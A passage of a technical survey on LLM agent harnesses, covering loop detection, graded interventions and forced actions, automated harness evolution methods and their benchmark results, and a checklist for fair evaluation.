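Every action and its result become part of the model's next input. The model has been trained to continue the existing patterns in a text, so if the last five entries show an agent trying the same useless command, a sixth attempt is a likely continuation.

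Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of a model's own earlier errors from the effect of long inputs. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. This was true even of very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were nearly perfect after an error-free history. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

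Adding numbers is very different from doing household tasks in a simulator, so Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from real agent benchmarks. They estimated that 48 percent of the failures in ALFWorld and 33 percent of those in WebShop looked similar. They concede that deciding which steps in these runs were mistakes is a matter of judgement.

Loops are common in other tests too. *TIDE* (2026) reports a loop ratio of 32.0 percent in FrozenLake, a small grid game, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the model whose failures shaped Life-Harness. Tasks with more looping had worse results, and larger models looped less. The lower rate in larger models need not contradict Sinha and colleagues, since these models may make fewer of the initial mistakes that lead to loops.

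One remedy is to remove old mistakes from the input. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer, and keeping fewer turns worked better. But their task requires only the latest total. An ALFWorld agent that loses the record of its early steps no longer knows which drawers it has searched, so the harness would have to keep a list of them. Instructing the model to recheck its earlier answers worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the rechecking filled their context windows, and it made almost no difference to the Qwen3 reasoning models.

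### Rules for detecting a stall

The simplest rule compares the latest tool call with earlier ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) turns each call and its arguments into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical calls. The harness reports a loop if a hash recurs within $W$ steps:

$$\exists\, i < j \le t: \quad \mathrm{hash}(a_i) = \mathrm{hash}(a_j) \ \text{ and } \ j - i \le W$$

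Taken literally, this rule flags an agent for going back to the fridge once, which it may have good reason to do. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts only identical calls in three or more consecutive turns, and found them in 12.4 percent of one model's runs and 28.9 percent of another's. Even this can flag normal behavior. One of the paper's examples is an agent that typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which is ordinary movement in many games. Comparing the results as well as the actions avoids this mistake, because an agent that is moving sees something new each time.

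Longer cycles need a different test. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) defines a loop as any sequence of at least three actions that occurs twice in a run. The more often an agent's runs contained such loops, the less often it succeeded (correlation −0.69). This doesn't prove that loops cause failure, because an agent that cannot solve a task has more time to repeat itself.

Four signs cover most of what Life-Harness looks for. The thresholds here are illustrative:

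| Sign | Simple rule | Possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Same action and same result three times in a row | Checking whether a customer has paid yet |
| Oscillation | The last four actions alternate between two | Going back and forth to compare two products |
| No-progress feedback | Three replies of "Nothing happens" in a row | Ruling out several possibilities one by one |
| Budget nearly exhausted | Ten steps left | A run that is about to finish anyway |

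### From a hint to a forced action

Life-Harness sends the model a hint, a warning or a directive, in increasing order of force, depending on the situation. A hint adds useful information and leaves the decision to the model. In OS tasks, for example, the harness points out that a file search has not covered subfolders. A warning flags a problem, such as a WebShop item that costs too much, and the harness gives that warning only once per item. With a directive, the harness requires a particular step, such as buying the item or going back at once when the agent lingers on a product page.

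A forced action is one the harness takes in the model's place. Near the end of a WebShop run, it clicks "buy now" if the button is visible and any required colour and size have been selected. In DBBench, it can submit a plausible answer if the model keeps running the same query.

Forcing an answer makes sense in a benchmark, where a wrong answer scores no worse than none. A customer shopping for a coat, however, would usually rather get no coat than the wrong one. For such cases, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that the agent stop, report what it has done and why it could not finish, suggest what the user could do, and save its state so the work can continue later.

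Every harness also needs a hard limit on steps or cost, because its own repair code can create an endless loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and found 68 cases in which nothing reliably limited how many times a path could repeat. In one, the program kept requesting a plan from the model until it could parse the reply. It discarded the parsing errors and had no retry limit, so a model that kept making the same formatting mistake could have run up costs indefinitely. The same can happen if an action layer blocks a call and prompts the model again without counting the retry as a step.

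### An ALFWorld loop, step by step

The following pseudocode combines the four signs with the graded responses. It is much simpler than Life-Harness's code, and its thresholds are invented.

The harness sets a strike counter to zero at the start of the run. After each step t, it calculates the number of steps left as B - t - 1, where B is the step budget, and checks whether the run has stalled. It treats the run as stalled if the last three action-result pairs are identical, the last four actions follow the pattern X, Y, X, Y, or the last three results are "Nothing happens".

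    if b <= 5 and one admissible action is certain to finish the task:
        force that action at the next step
    else if stalled:
        strikes = strikes + 1
        if strikes == 1: add a hint
        if strikes == 2: add a warning
        if strikes >= 3: add a directive that names an admissible action
    else:
        strikes = 0

    if b == 10: add a budget warning
```

Suppose the task is to heat a mug and put it on desk 1. With $B = 50$, the steps run from $t = 0$ to $t = 49$. The agent has spent a long time searching, and at $t = 28$ it finally stands at the microwave with the mug in its hand. It then tries to heat the mug by operating the microwave door:

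| $t$ | Action | Steps left | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | open microwave 1 | 20 | Nothing |
| 30 | close microwave 1 | 19 | Nothing |
| 31 | open microwave 1 | 18 | Nothing |
| 32 | close microwave 1 | 17 | Hint: opening and closing the door does not heat the mug |
| 33 | open microwave 1 | 16 | Warning: five steps without progress |
| 34 | close microwave 1 | 15 | Directive: use "heat mug 1 with microwave 1" |
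| 35 | heat mug 1 with microwave 1 | 14 | Resets the strikes to zero |
| 36–43 | Visits eight cabinets | 13–6 | Budget warning at $t = 39$ |
| 44 | go to desk 1 | 5 | Prepares to force the last action |
| 45 | put mug 1 in/on desk 1 (forced) | 4 | The task is complete |

The environment accepted every opening and closing of the door, so the agent never received an error message, and only the alternating pattern revealed the loop. The visits to the cabinets are just as useless, but no stall rule fires because each action and result is new. Detecting this kind of wandering requires code that accounts for the mug belonging on the desk, and Life-Harness has such code for ALFWorld. It also forces the final "put", but only when the agent is holding the right object and the action is certain to finish the task. If the model chooses an important action of its own in the meantime, the harness drops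 the forced one.

Xu and colleagues do not report separately how much the budget warnings contribute.

### Interrupting a run that would have succeeded

The agent might also have found the right command on its own at $t = 33$, and a badly timed message could have disrupted it. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such disruption happens. At each step, a small trained model, the critic, estimated how likely the run was to fail. When the estimate exceeded 60 percent, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent try again, or kept the action and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 steps. The critic predicted failure well on unseen tasks, ranking a failing case above a successful one about 94 percent of the time.

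The success rates are percentages and include the best result from four variants of the intervention. Answering HotPotQA questions requires facts from several documents.

| Model | HotPotQA, left alone | HotPotQA, best variant | ALFWorld, left alone | ALFWorld, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 14.7 | 15.8 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.5 | 16.1 | 16.6 |

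To explain the pattern, let $p$ be the share of runs that fail without intervention, $r$ the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and $d$ the share of successes that it spoils. The success rate then changes by

$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is positive only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-8B failed about 89 percent of the time, and the estimates were $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$. The threshold is therefore 82 percent, and the predicted gain is $0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56$, or about 4.5 points. (The best variant gained 2.8 points on the full set of tasks.) If the agent had failed only half the time, the same intervention would have cost it 22 points. An intervention tuned on a weak model can thus harm a stronger one, much like an action check that sometimes blocks legal calls.

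On HotPotQA, nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer and the interruption led it to abandon that answer. Qwen3-8B scored 53.0 percent with a simple rule of waiting until after step 5 to intervene, close to the 54.0 percent it scored with the critic at its best threshold. Both scores were below the 57.0 percent it reached without intervention.

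Life-Harness's loop rules should do less damage than the critic's warnings, which contained only a prediction of likely failure. The loop rules fire only after several fruitless steps, and their messages are about the environment. But more informative messages don't always help. When Vasudev and colleagues had the agent's own model write an explanation tailored to the situation, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.7 to 54.0 percent, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7 to 24.7 percent. It is therefore worth running about 50 tasks with and without the interventions before switching them on, and repeating the test for each new model.

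The potential gain from intervening is also limited. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that even a critic that intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail could add just 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA. Letting each run finish, starting a second one and always picking the better of the two would add 6.7 to 11.0 points. However, this alternative needs a reliable way to choose between the runs, and it doesn't suit tasks where the first attempt may do something irreversible, such as cancelling a flight.

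### Adding facts to the environment's replies

For the airline, retail and telecom domains, Life-Harness's inventory lists no loop detection in the trajectory layer at all. There, the layer adds useful facts to the results of tool calls, whether or not the run has stalled:

| Tool result | What the harness adds |
|---|---|
| Cancelled flight reservation | The exact refund and the payment method that receives it |
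| Product details in the shop | The number of available versions, and the cheapest and most expensive of them |
| Details of an out-of-stock item | A reminder that the customer can still return or exchange one they own |
| Customer's phone account | The line that matches the number the customer is calling from |
| Customer's bills | The overdue ones, and the steps for restoring the line |

When a customer wants the cheapest available version of a lamp, the shop's tool returns every version with its price and availability, and the model has to leave out the unavailable ones and compare the rest. With the added line, it only has to read the answer. The refund amount helps similarly, because the model must often tell the customer the total and can easily make a mistake when adding up several payments.

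A shop could build the same improvement into its own software, and most developers would consider it good design. But it adds text to the input. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserting blocks of text into a long run hurt a model's ability to keep a simple running count far more than its ability to process the current step. Additions should therefore be short, and any counting, including tracking the number of steps left, is safer in code.

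### Adapting the interface or solving the task

The harness handles much more of the task in ALFWorld than in the customer-service example, where picking the cheapest lamp is a small part of the work. Before the run, its code identifies the target object, the destination and the order of subgoals, such as find, take, heat, go to the destination and put. After each observation, it updates a record of where the agent is, what it holds, which places it has visited and where it has seen objects. It then proposes a next action from those currently allowed.

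This is arguably still interface adaptation. The record of the house comes from the agent's observations, so it works like a notebook for a model that loses track of them. The rules apply to any house, and the model can ignore a proposal. The code also depends on the model, since Llama-xLAM-2-8B solved only 11.9 percent of the tasks with the full harness. *EnactOpt* (Feng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides some outside support. It started from a harness that solved 66.1 percent of ALFWorld tasks and raised this to 92.7 percent by revising only written skills and the code that selects and arranges what the agent has observed. That harness could not force an action, so a high score doesn't require forced actions.

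The case that Life-Harness contains a hand-built planner is stronger, meaning that code written for this one environment does much of the planning, though a language model wrote most of that code. A find–take–heat–put sequence with a tracker and a proposed action at each step is a plan, and a model that copies the proposals needs to do little planning itself. The scores fit this reading. Without the harness, 15 of the 18 models scored between 5.5 and 90.8 percent on ALFWorld, and with it those 15 scored between 82 and 93 percent. If the harness had merely removed obstacles, larger differences would probably have remained between a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 and a 2026 reasoning model. Removing only the trajectory layer also cut Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy by 86.5 percent in relative terms. The low score of Llama-xLAM-2-8B shows only that a model must be able to follow the proposals.

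The ALFWorld result is therefore good evidence that a small model and specialised code can do these chores together, which may be all that a developer with a fixed environment needs. But it does little to show that the small model could already plan and was held back only by its interface. The first-command templates that the harness supplies in OS and DBBench raise the same doubt, to a lesser degree.

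Readers can judge such a result for themselves if an evaluation reports the following:

- What the code reads. ALFWorld can supply a list of all currently admissible commands, which its original agent, BUTLER, did not use when writing its commands. If the harness uses this list, the evaluation should state whether the unaided model saw it too.
- How often the code proposed or forced an action, how often the model followed a proposal, and how many successful runs included a forced action.
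- The score with forced actions switched off, and again with the proposals switched off but the warnings left on.
- The score when a trivial program replaces the model and accepts every proposal. If it comes close to the model's score, the code is solving the task.
- The score of a simpler method with the same resources. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, call for comparisons with repeated attempts that receive the same feedback and computing budget, and for final tests on held-out tasks.

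## Building the layers from failed runs and testing each change

A person could write the rules, skills and checks described so far, but would first have to read a great many failed runs. In Life-Harness, GPT-5.5 reads recordings of runs, edits the harness, submits the new version for testing and starts again with new recordings. Researchers call this repeated automatic editing "harness evolution".

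### One round of evolution

Xu and colleagues ran six rounds in each environment, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the solver. A round goes as follows:

1. The solver attempts a batch of up to 50 training tasks with the current harness.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the runs, the harness and the results of its earlier proposals. It looks for failures that recur and compares them with successful runs.
3. It adds, revises or removes rules and code in one or more of the four layers.
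4. A program checks the form of the new harness and replays recorded runs through it to see whether the code works. If not, GPT-5.5 gets up to three attempts to repair it.
5. The benchmark's own scorer compares the old and new harnesses on the same batch.
6. The new harness replaces the old one only if it solves more tasks. After a tie or a loss the old one stays, and the next round uses a new batch.

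After the last round, Xu and colleagues freeze the harness and test it on the held-out tasks.

The replay in step 4 cannot replace the comparison in step 5, because the solver's actions in a recording are fixed. If the new harness blocks a booking, the recording doesn't show what the solver would have proposed instead.

The method needs few training tasks. Xu and colleagues used 100 each for ALFWorld, WebShop, OS and DBBench, 90 for AppWorld, 74 each for retail and telecom, and 30 for airline. Six batches of 50 tasks add up to 300, more than any of these sets contains, so the same tasks repeat in later rounds.

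Scores on a single batch are noisy. In retail, the six rounds had scores of 40, 32, 48, 30, 50 and 42 percent. The harness could change only when the new version did better on its batch, so the choice of tasks and chance probably explain much of this movement.

### How often a useless edit passes

Suppose that an edit makes no difference to the solver's chance of success on any task. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the new harness solves in this comparison, and $c$ the number that only the old one solves. The edit passes if $b > c$. Since neither harness is better, $b > c$ is exactly as likely as $c > b$, and so

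$$P(b > c) = \frac{1 - P(b = c)}{2}$$

Tasks that the solver always solves or always fails do not affect the result. Suppose that $m$ of the 50 tasks are unsettled, meaning that the solver succeeds on each of them half the time. The chance of a tie is then

$$P(b = c) = \binom{2m}{m} \Big/ 4^m$$

For $m = 10$ this is 17.6 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that the useless edit passes. Other values give:

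| Unsettled tasks among the 50 | Chance that a useless edit passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 20 | 44% |
| 50 | 46% |

With ten unsettled tasks, at least one of six consecutive useless edits would pass 96 percent of the time. Even an edit that permanently breaks one task the solver used to solve would pass 25 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes that the solver attempts each task once with each harness and that, for a given task, the two results are independent. Testing both harnesses on the same tasks keeps differences in task difficulty from skewing the comparison, but results on the same task can still vary by chance from run to run.

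Independence is only an approximation here. Xu and colleagues set the solver's sampling temperature to zero, so it chooses the most likely token each time. In a deterministic environment, a new check that never fires should therefore change nothing, and the rule rejects the edit because the results tie. But one extra sentence in the prompt can alter the solver's choices at every later step, so results may still flip for reasons unrelated to the edit's quality. In the customer-service domains, the simulated customer adds further variation.

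A stricter rule could require the new harness to solve at least four more tasks than the old one. With ten unsettled tasks, a useless edit would then pass only 6 percent of the time, but the rule would also reject many small, real improvements. Requiring an improvement on each of two separate batches would let through 17 percent of useless edits.

A second batch also guards against overfitting, which the calculation leaves out. GPT-5.5 has read the runs on the same tasks that decide whether its edit stays, so it can write rules that help on those tasks but not on others. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by taking edits that improve the score on a small training batch and testing them on a development set of other tasks. At the end, it runs the harness with the highest development score once on a third set, the test tasks.

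### What Meta-Harness and AHE do differently

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives its editor, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, more freedom and much more to read. Every earlier harness stays on disk with its code, scores and complete runs, and the editor may start from any of them or rewrite the whole program. Each version that works joins the archive without a keep-or-discard step, and the choice among them comes at the end. A typical search tests about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations.

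One evaluation can generate up to 10 million tokens of logs, far more than a model can read at once, so the editor searches them with ordinary file commands. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per iteration. In a text-classification test, the median harness reached 50.0 percent accuracy when the editor could read the full logs, 34.9 percent when it had only scores and summaries, and 34.6 percent when it had only scores.

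*Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE; Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses summaries but keeps the original runs available. A debugging agent analyses the runs on each task and writes an overview for the editor. The harness consists of seven kinds of files: system prompts, tool descriptions, tool code, skills, long-term memory, settings for sub-agents, and middleware, which is code that runs around the model's calls and actions. Each edit comes with a written prediction of which tasks it should fix and which it might break. After the next round, AHE compares the predictions with the results and reverts edits that did not work, file by file.

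AHE's editor predicted 51 percent of the tasks that AHE newly solved, compared with 11 percent for random guesses. But it predicted only 11 percent of the tasks that began to fail, compared with 5 percent for random guesses. A model's explanation of why its edit is safe therefore can't replace rerunning the tasks that used to succeed.

Xu and colleagues ran all three methods for six rounds with the same solver, editing model and training batches. These are the tokens that the analysis and editing used, in millions:

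| Environment | Life-Harness | Meta-Harness | AHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 24 | 37 | 96 |
| WebShop | 38 | 37 | 104 |
| OS | 26 | 27 | 94 |
| DBBench | 11 | 33 | 105 |
| Airline | 36 | 53 | 64 |
| Retail | 26 | 14 | 93 |
| Telecom | 43 | 21 | 88 |
| Total | 203 | 222 | 644 |

This does not include the solver's own runs. Life-Harness also had the highest average score on the held-out tasks, although AHE scored higher in ALFWorld and telecom. The comparison may put Meta-Harness at a disadvantage, since it ran for six rounds instead of its usual 20.

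Meta-Harness's result on the airline tasks shows why held-out tasks are necessary. On the held-out tasks, the solver succeeded 35.0 percent of the time without the new harness and 11.7 percent with it. The training scores did not reveal this drop, because they were 30 percent in all six rounds.

### When more components do not help

An editor that can add a component in every round tends to produce a large harness. Lin and colleagues tested each part of their harness on Terminal-Bench 2 with GPT-5.4 by adding it alone to the simple starting harness. Long-term memory added 5.6 points, tools 3.3 and middleware 2.2, for a total of 11.1, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. The new system prompt by itself lowered the score by 2.3 points. They explain that the memory, the middleware and the prompt all make the agent recheck its work, so together they waste steps on long tasks.

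Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *HARBOR*, describe a less successful attempt. Over several rounds, they added published techniques to a coding agent at JPMorgan and ran it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 with a small model, GPT-5.4 nano:

| Harness | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| All extensions off | 15 |
| Five extensions for caching, memory, compression, reuse of past runs and prediction of tool calls | 17 |
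| The same five, with a step in which the model reviews its own answer | 13 |
| The same five, with three other published techniques and no self-review | 12 |

Problems visible in the logs explain much of the decline. When the model reviewed its answers, most of its changes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. One of the three techniques shortened long tool results before the harness stored them, so later steps lacked details such as line numbers. The other two never took effect because the harness wrote notes about failures but never retrieved them, and never used the predictions of the next tool call.

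Sengupta and Wang then let a program, HARBOR, choose which extensions to switch on. HARBOR builds a statistical model of how the extensions affect the score and uses it to pick the next combination to test. It returned a harness with two extensions, which also solved 17 tasks.

Neither score of 17 is good evidence of an improvement over 15. Sengupta and Wang give a margin of error of three tasks either way, but the 90 percent interval they name is about six tasks either way. The scores in HARBOR's five full tests were 17, 14, 15, 19 and 18, and the 19 came from a harness whose two extensions never ran.

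A component can also fail because the search gives it too few attempts. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided a written harness for ALFWorld into four parts: the agent's role, its strategy, format rules, and control rules for noticing and correcting mistakes. They split 64 attempts at training tasks evenly among the parts, and 16 attempts each was too few for the optimiser to test and accept even one edit. All four parts stayed empty, so the final harness was identical to the original. Its measured success rate was still 65.7 percent, against 64.2 for the original, which gives an idea of the noise in the measurements.

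When Nguyen and colleagues spent 32 attempts on the control rules alone, success rose to 76.1 percent. The useful rules were simple, such as not repeating an action that had returned "Nothing happens" and opening a closed container before taking something out. The new harness solved 22 tasks that the original failed and failed six that the original solved, which would rarely happen by chance ($p = 0.0046$). The control rules were the best of four parts tested on the same tasks, but multiplying by four to correct for this still gives a $p$ of only 0.018. A further run with all 64 attempts reached 72.4 percent, a less certain gain ($p = 0.07$). In WebShop, the optimiser found no control rule worth keeping, even with the whole budget.

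### Comparing evolution with repeated attempts

Across all the configurations Sengupta and Wang ran, the agent solved 81 of the 89 tasks at least once. They take the gap between 17 and 81 as a sign of how much a better choice of extensions could achieve. But an agent that attempts the same tasks repeatedly will solve more of them by luck, even if its harness never changes.

Harness evolution in general has this problem, since it also involves many attempts at the same tasks. Lee and colleagues and Lin and colleagues each used all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to develop their harness and then reported its score on those same tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is too small to split, and they searched their harnesses for text copied from particular tasks. That search cannot remove the effect of luck when the highest-scoring harness is selected. If ten equally good harnesses have scores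 with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points above that harness's true performance.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues therefore compared evolution with simpler ways of spending the same budget on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, allowed five attempts per task and averaged two runs of each experiment. All methods started from a harness with a single shell tool:

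- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one.
- Sequential refinement shows the model a summary of its last attempt before it tries again.
- Harness evolution revises one shared harness over five rounds. Wang and colleagues used AHE for this, without the component that collects ideas from outside sources.
- Per-task revision gives each task its own harness and revises it after every attempt.

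In one setting, the methods could use the benchmark's tests to see whether an attempt had succeeded. In the other, the model had to judge its own work. The averages over the three models, in percent, were:

| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
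| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Per-task revision | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without tests, evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness alone. With them, it gained 2.1 points, while parallel sampling gained 14.4.

The gap between 82.0 and 69.7 percent overstates the weakness of evolution. Parallel sampling gets credit for a task if any of its five attempts passes the tests, while 69.7 percent is the success rate of a single attempt with the evolved harness. When evolution also gets credit for any success in five attempts, the gap shrinks to 3 points. Parallel sampling also needs five attempts at every future task and a test to identify the right one, whereas a good harness would keep helping with a single attempt and no test.

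That advantage exists only if the harness works on new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved it on 45 tasks, used another 10 to choose a version and tested that version on the remaining 34. The average success rate across the three models was 63.2 percent both before and after. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the budget did not help Opus, which went from 63.3 to 63.0 percent. With 34 tasks and two runs, each success changes a model's score by about 1.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points but is unlikely to have missed one of ten.

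Lin and colleagues' own test on new tasks is consistent with this. The harness that AHE had built on Terminal-Bench solved 75.6 percent of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, only two problems more than the starting harness (75.2 percent), although the agent used 12 percent fewer tokens. The harness also raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but those gains were measured on the original 89 Terminal-Bench tasks.

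AutoSaddler is the main counterevidence. Park and colleagues report that, with its additional development set, it gained 10.0 points on held-out tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 9.6 on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and 9.0 on GAIA2, another test of long agent tasks. Only part of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks can be in the test set, so the 10.0-point gain there amounts to fewer than nine tasks. Still, given gains of this size on three benchmarks, evolution can probably produce a reusable coding harness in at least some cases.

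The edits may explain why Wang and colleagues saw so little benefit. In per-task revision, many edits recorded facts about a single task. One specified which version of the proof program Coq to install before building a particular compiler, and another listed the column names of a particular dataset. Such notes save time on a second attempt at the same task but don't help with other tasks. The shared harness received more general advice, such as producing a result early and checking the requirements before finishing, but a set of hard tasks remained unsolved.

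Wang and colleagues did not count the compute used for editing, which they describe as very small compared with that of another attempt. The amount isn't always small, since AHE's analysis and editing used more than 300,000 tokens per training task in each round of Xu and colleagues' tests. Including these tokens would have made evolution look worse.

### Why revising the harness worked in games

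ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small visual games whose rules and goals the player must discover. For each level, the score compares the number of actions that a person and the agent needed:

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{a_{\text{human}}}{a_{\text{agent}}}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and the final score runs from 0 to 100.

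Wang and colleagues started from VISTA, a harness designed for these games, and gave each agent up to 2,000 actions per game. In one version the harness stayed fixed. In another the agent could keep notes, and in the third it could also write skills, tools and automatic rules for itself while playing. The averages over 25 games were:

| Model | Fixed harness | Notes only | Full harness revision |
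|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

With full revision, Opus scored higher than with the fixed harness in 19 games and lower in four, a split too lopsided to be chance. It wrote about 11 tools per game and used them about 130 times. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra misjudged the size of the symbols it needed to match and, with notes alone, cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it made one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and finished all six levels in 256 actions.

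Gains were smaller on five longer games and simulators from another benchmark, EdgeBench. Over 12 hours, periodic revision raised the average best score of Opus 4.8 from 48.3 to 54.7 and that of GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8.

Wang and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference between the games and Terminal-Bench. The models already solved most of the terminal tasks, and the remaining failures may be due to the model. A shell and a short prompt are enough for most tasks that a model can solve, so a better harness can add little. They add that models may have been trained on similar tasks, or may not yet be good enough at revising a whole harness. In the games, the models had much more room to improve, the rules were unfamiliar, and the environment gave feedback throughout.

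The levels of a game also share their symbols and rules, unlike the tasks in Terminal-Bench, so a tool the agent writes on the first level can be useful on the next five.

The game results also have limits. In ARC-AGI-3, the budget counts only actions in the game, not the time and tokens an agent uses to write and run tools, so the comparison doesn't control for compute. Neither benchmark includes a held-out test here, since the agent revises the harness for the game it is playing. The benefit may also depend on the model being neither too weak nor too strong. VISTA's developers report that Claude Opus 5.0 achieved perfect scores on all 25 games with notes alone.

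### What Life-Harness's held-out results answer

Life-Harness's environments are more like the games than like Terminal-Bench, because all tasks in one environment share the same rules and tools. Xu and colleagues measured their gains on held-out tasks, so the gains can't come from remembering the answers to those tasks or from repeated attempts at them.

AHE gives the clearest comparison because both studies tested it. It produced no gain on held-out Terminal-Bench tasks. On Xu and colleagues' held-out tasks, it raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 16.5 to 89.0 percent in ALFWorld and from 25.8 to 95.0 percent in telecom, but did not help in airline or retail. The kind of environment probably explains much of the difference between the studies, but the models also differed. Xu and colleagues used a far weaker solver, which had more room to improve, and a much stronger model to edit the harness.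 In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each model edited its own harness.

Xu and colleagues did not give the unaided solver extra attempts and a way to choose among them, so the comparison at equal budgets remains partly open. Their repeated runs allow a rough estimate. In telecom, one attempt with Life-Harness succeeded 90 percent of the time, while three attempts without it would have solved 47.5 percent of the tasks even with a perfect choice among them. Three attempts would have done slightly better in airline, at 65 percent against 60, and in retail, at 70 percent against 63. But a customer-service agent usually can't make three attempts and keep the best one, because actions such as booking a flight have real effects.

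Whether evolving a harness is worth the cost also depends on how often the harness will be used. Suppose an attempt in telecom takes 50,000 tokens and the alternative to a harness is three attempts instead of one. The harness then saves 100,000 tokens per customer, and the savings match the 43 million tokens spent on editing after about 430 customers. The true number would be higher, because GPT-5.5's tokens cost more than a small solver's and the training runs also cost money. That expense is still small for a busy help desk, but for a task that arises only once, the money is better spent on another attempt.

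### A checklist for a fair test

1. Divide the tasks into training, development and test sets before the first edit. Keep near-duplicates, such as two versions of the same request, in the same set.
2. Fix the solver, the scorer and the limits on steps and time, and make sure the editing model cannot change them. AHE makes these files read-only.
3. Run the old and new harnesses on the same tasks, several times each. Report how many tasks the new one gained and how many it lost, since an unchanged average can hide both.
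4. Check in the logs that every new component actually ran.
5. Remove components one at a time, and drop those that make no difference.
6. Give repeated attempts the same budget and feedback as the evolution process, including the tokens spent on editing. If no test will be available in real use, don't let either method use one to pick its final answer.
7. Repeat the whole evolution process from the start at least once, because a single search may have been lucky. Report how many harnesses each search tried.
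8. Run the chosen harness on the test tasks only after all editing has stopped. If the result leads to another edit, those tasks have become development tasks, and the next version needs new ones.

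## How much has been gained, and with which models

Xu and colleagues built each environment's harness with a single small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then reused it unchanged with 17 other open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. On held-out tasks, the harnesses raised the small model's average success rate from 27.9 to 59.5 percent across four AgentBench environments (ALFWorld, WebShop, OS and DBBench) and from 36.3 to 71.0 percent across the three customer-service domains. They also made the model more consistent, raising the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts from 7.5 to 77.5 percent in telecom and from 5 to 50 percent in airline.

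Eighteen models and eight environments make 144 combinations. The harness raised the score in 132 of them, left it unchanged in four and lowered it in eight. Seven of the eight losses came in customer service, and seven involved Qwen's newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Averaging the results for individual models shows how much these six reasoning models differ from the other twelve (scores in percent, gains in percentage points):

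| Environment | Reasoning models, no harness | Gain | Other models, no harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 72.2 | 18.7 | 25.5 | 49.9 |
| WebShop | 37.5 | 6.3 | 28.3 | 15.8 |
| OS | 48.7 | 5.7 | 27.7 | 6.8 |
| DBBench | 63.4 | 8.4 | 40.9 | 20.2 |
| Airline | 84.7 | 0.6 | 32.2 | 19.1 |
| Retail | 82.4 | 0.7 | 43.1 | 8.1 |
| Telecom | 96.7 | 1.2 | 34.6 | 22.6 |

The table omits AppWorld, where the average gain over all 18 models was 5.3 points. In customer service, the reasoning models already solved most tasks, so the harness could add little. That doesn't explain why they gained only 6.3 points on WebShop, where they failed more than 60 percent of the tasks.

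The strongest commercial models also gained little. The harness added 2.8 points for GPT-5.5 (the model that had written it), 4.4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since succeeded all three.

A developer could also have replaced Qwen3-4B-Instruct with Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model of the same size that reasons before answering. Without a harness, the newer model scored higher in the airline, retail, telecom and OS environments than the older model did with one. The older model with the harness scored higher in ALFWorld, WebShop and DBBench. The harness also improved the newer model in all seven environments, so the two upgrades can be combined.

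### How low baselines inflate an average

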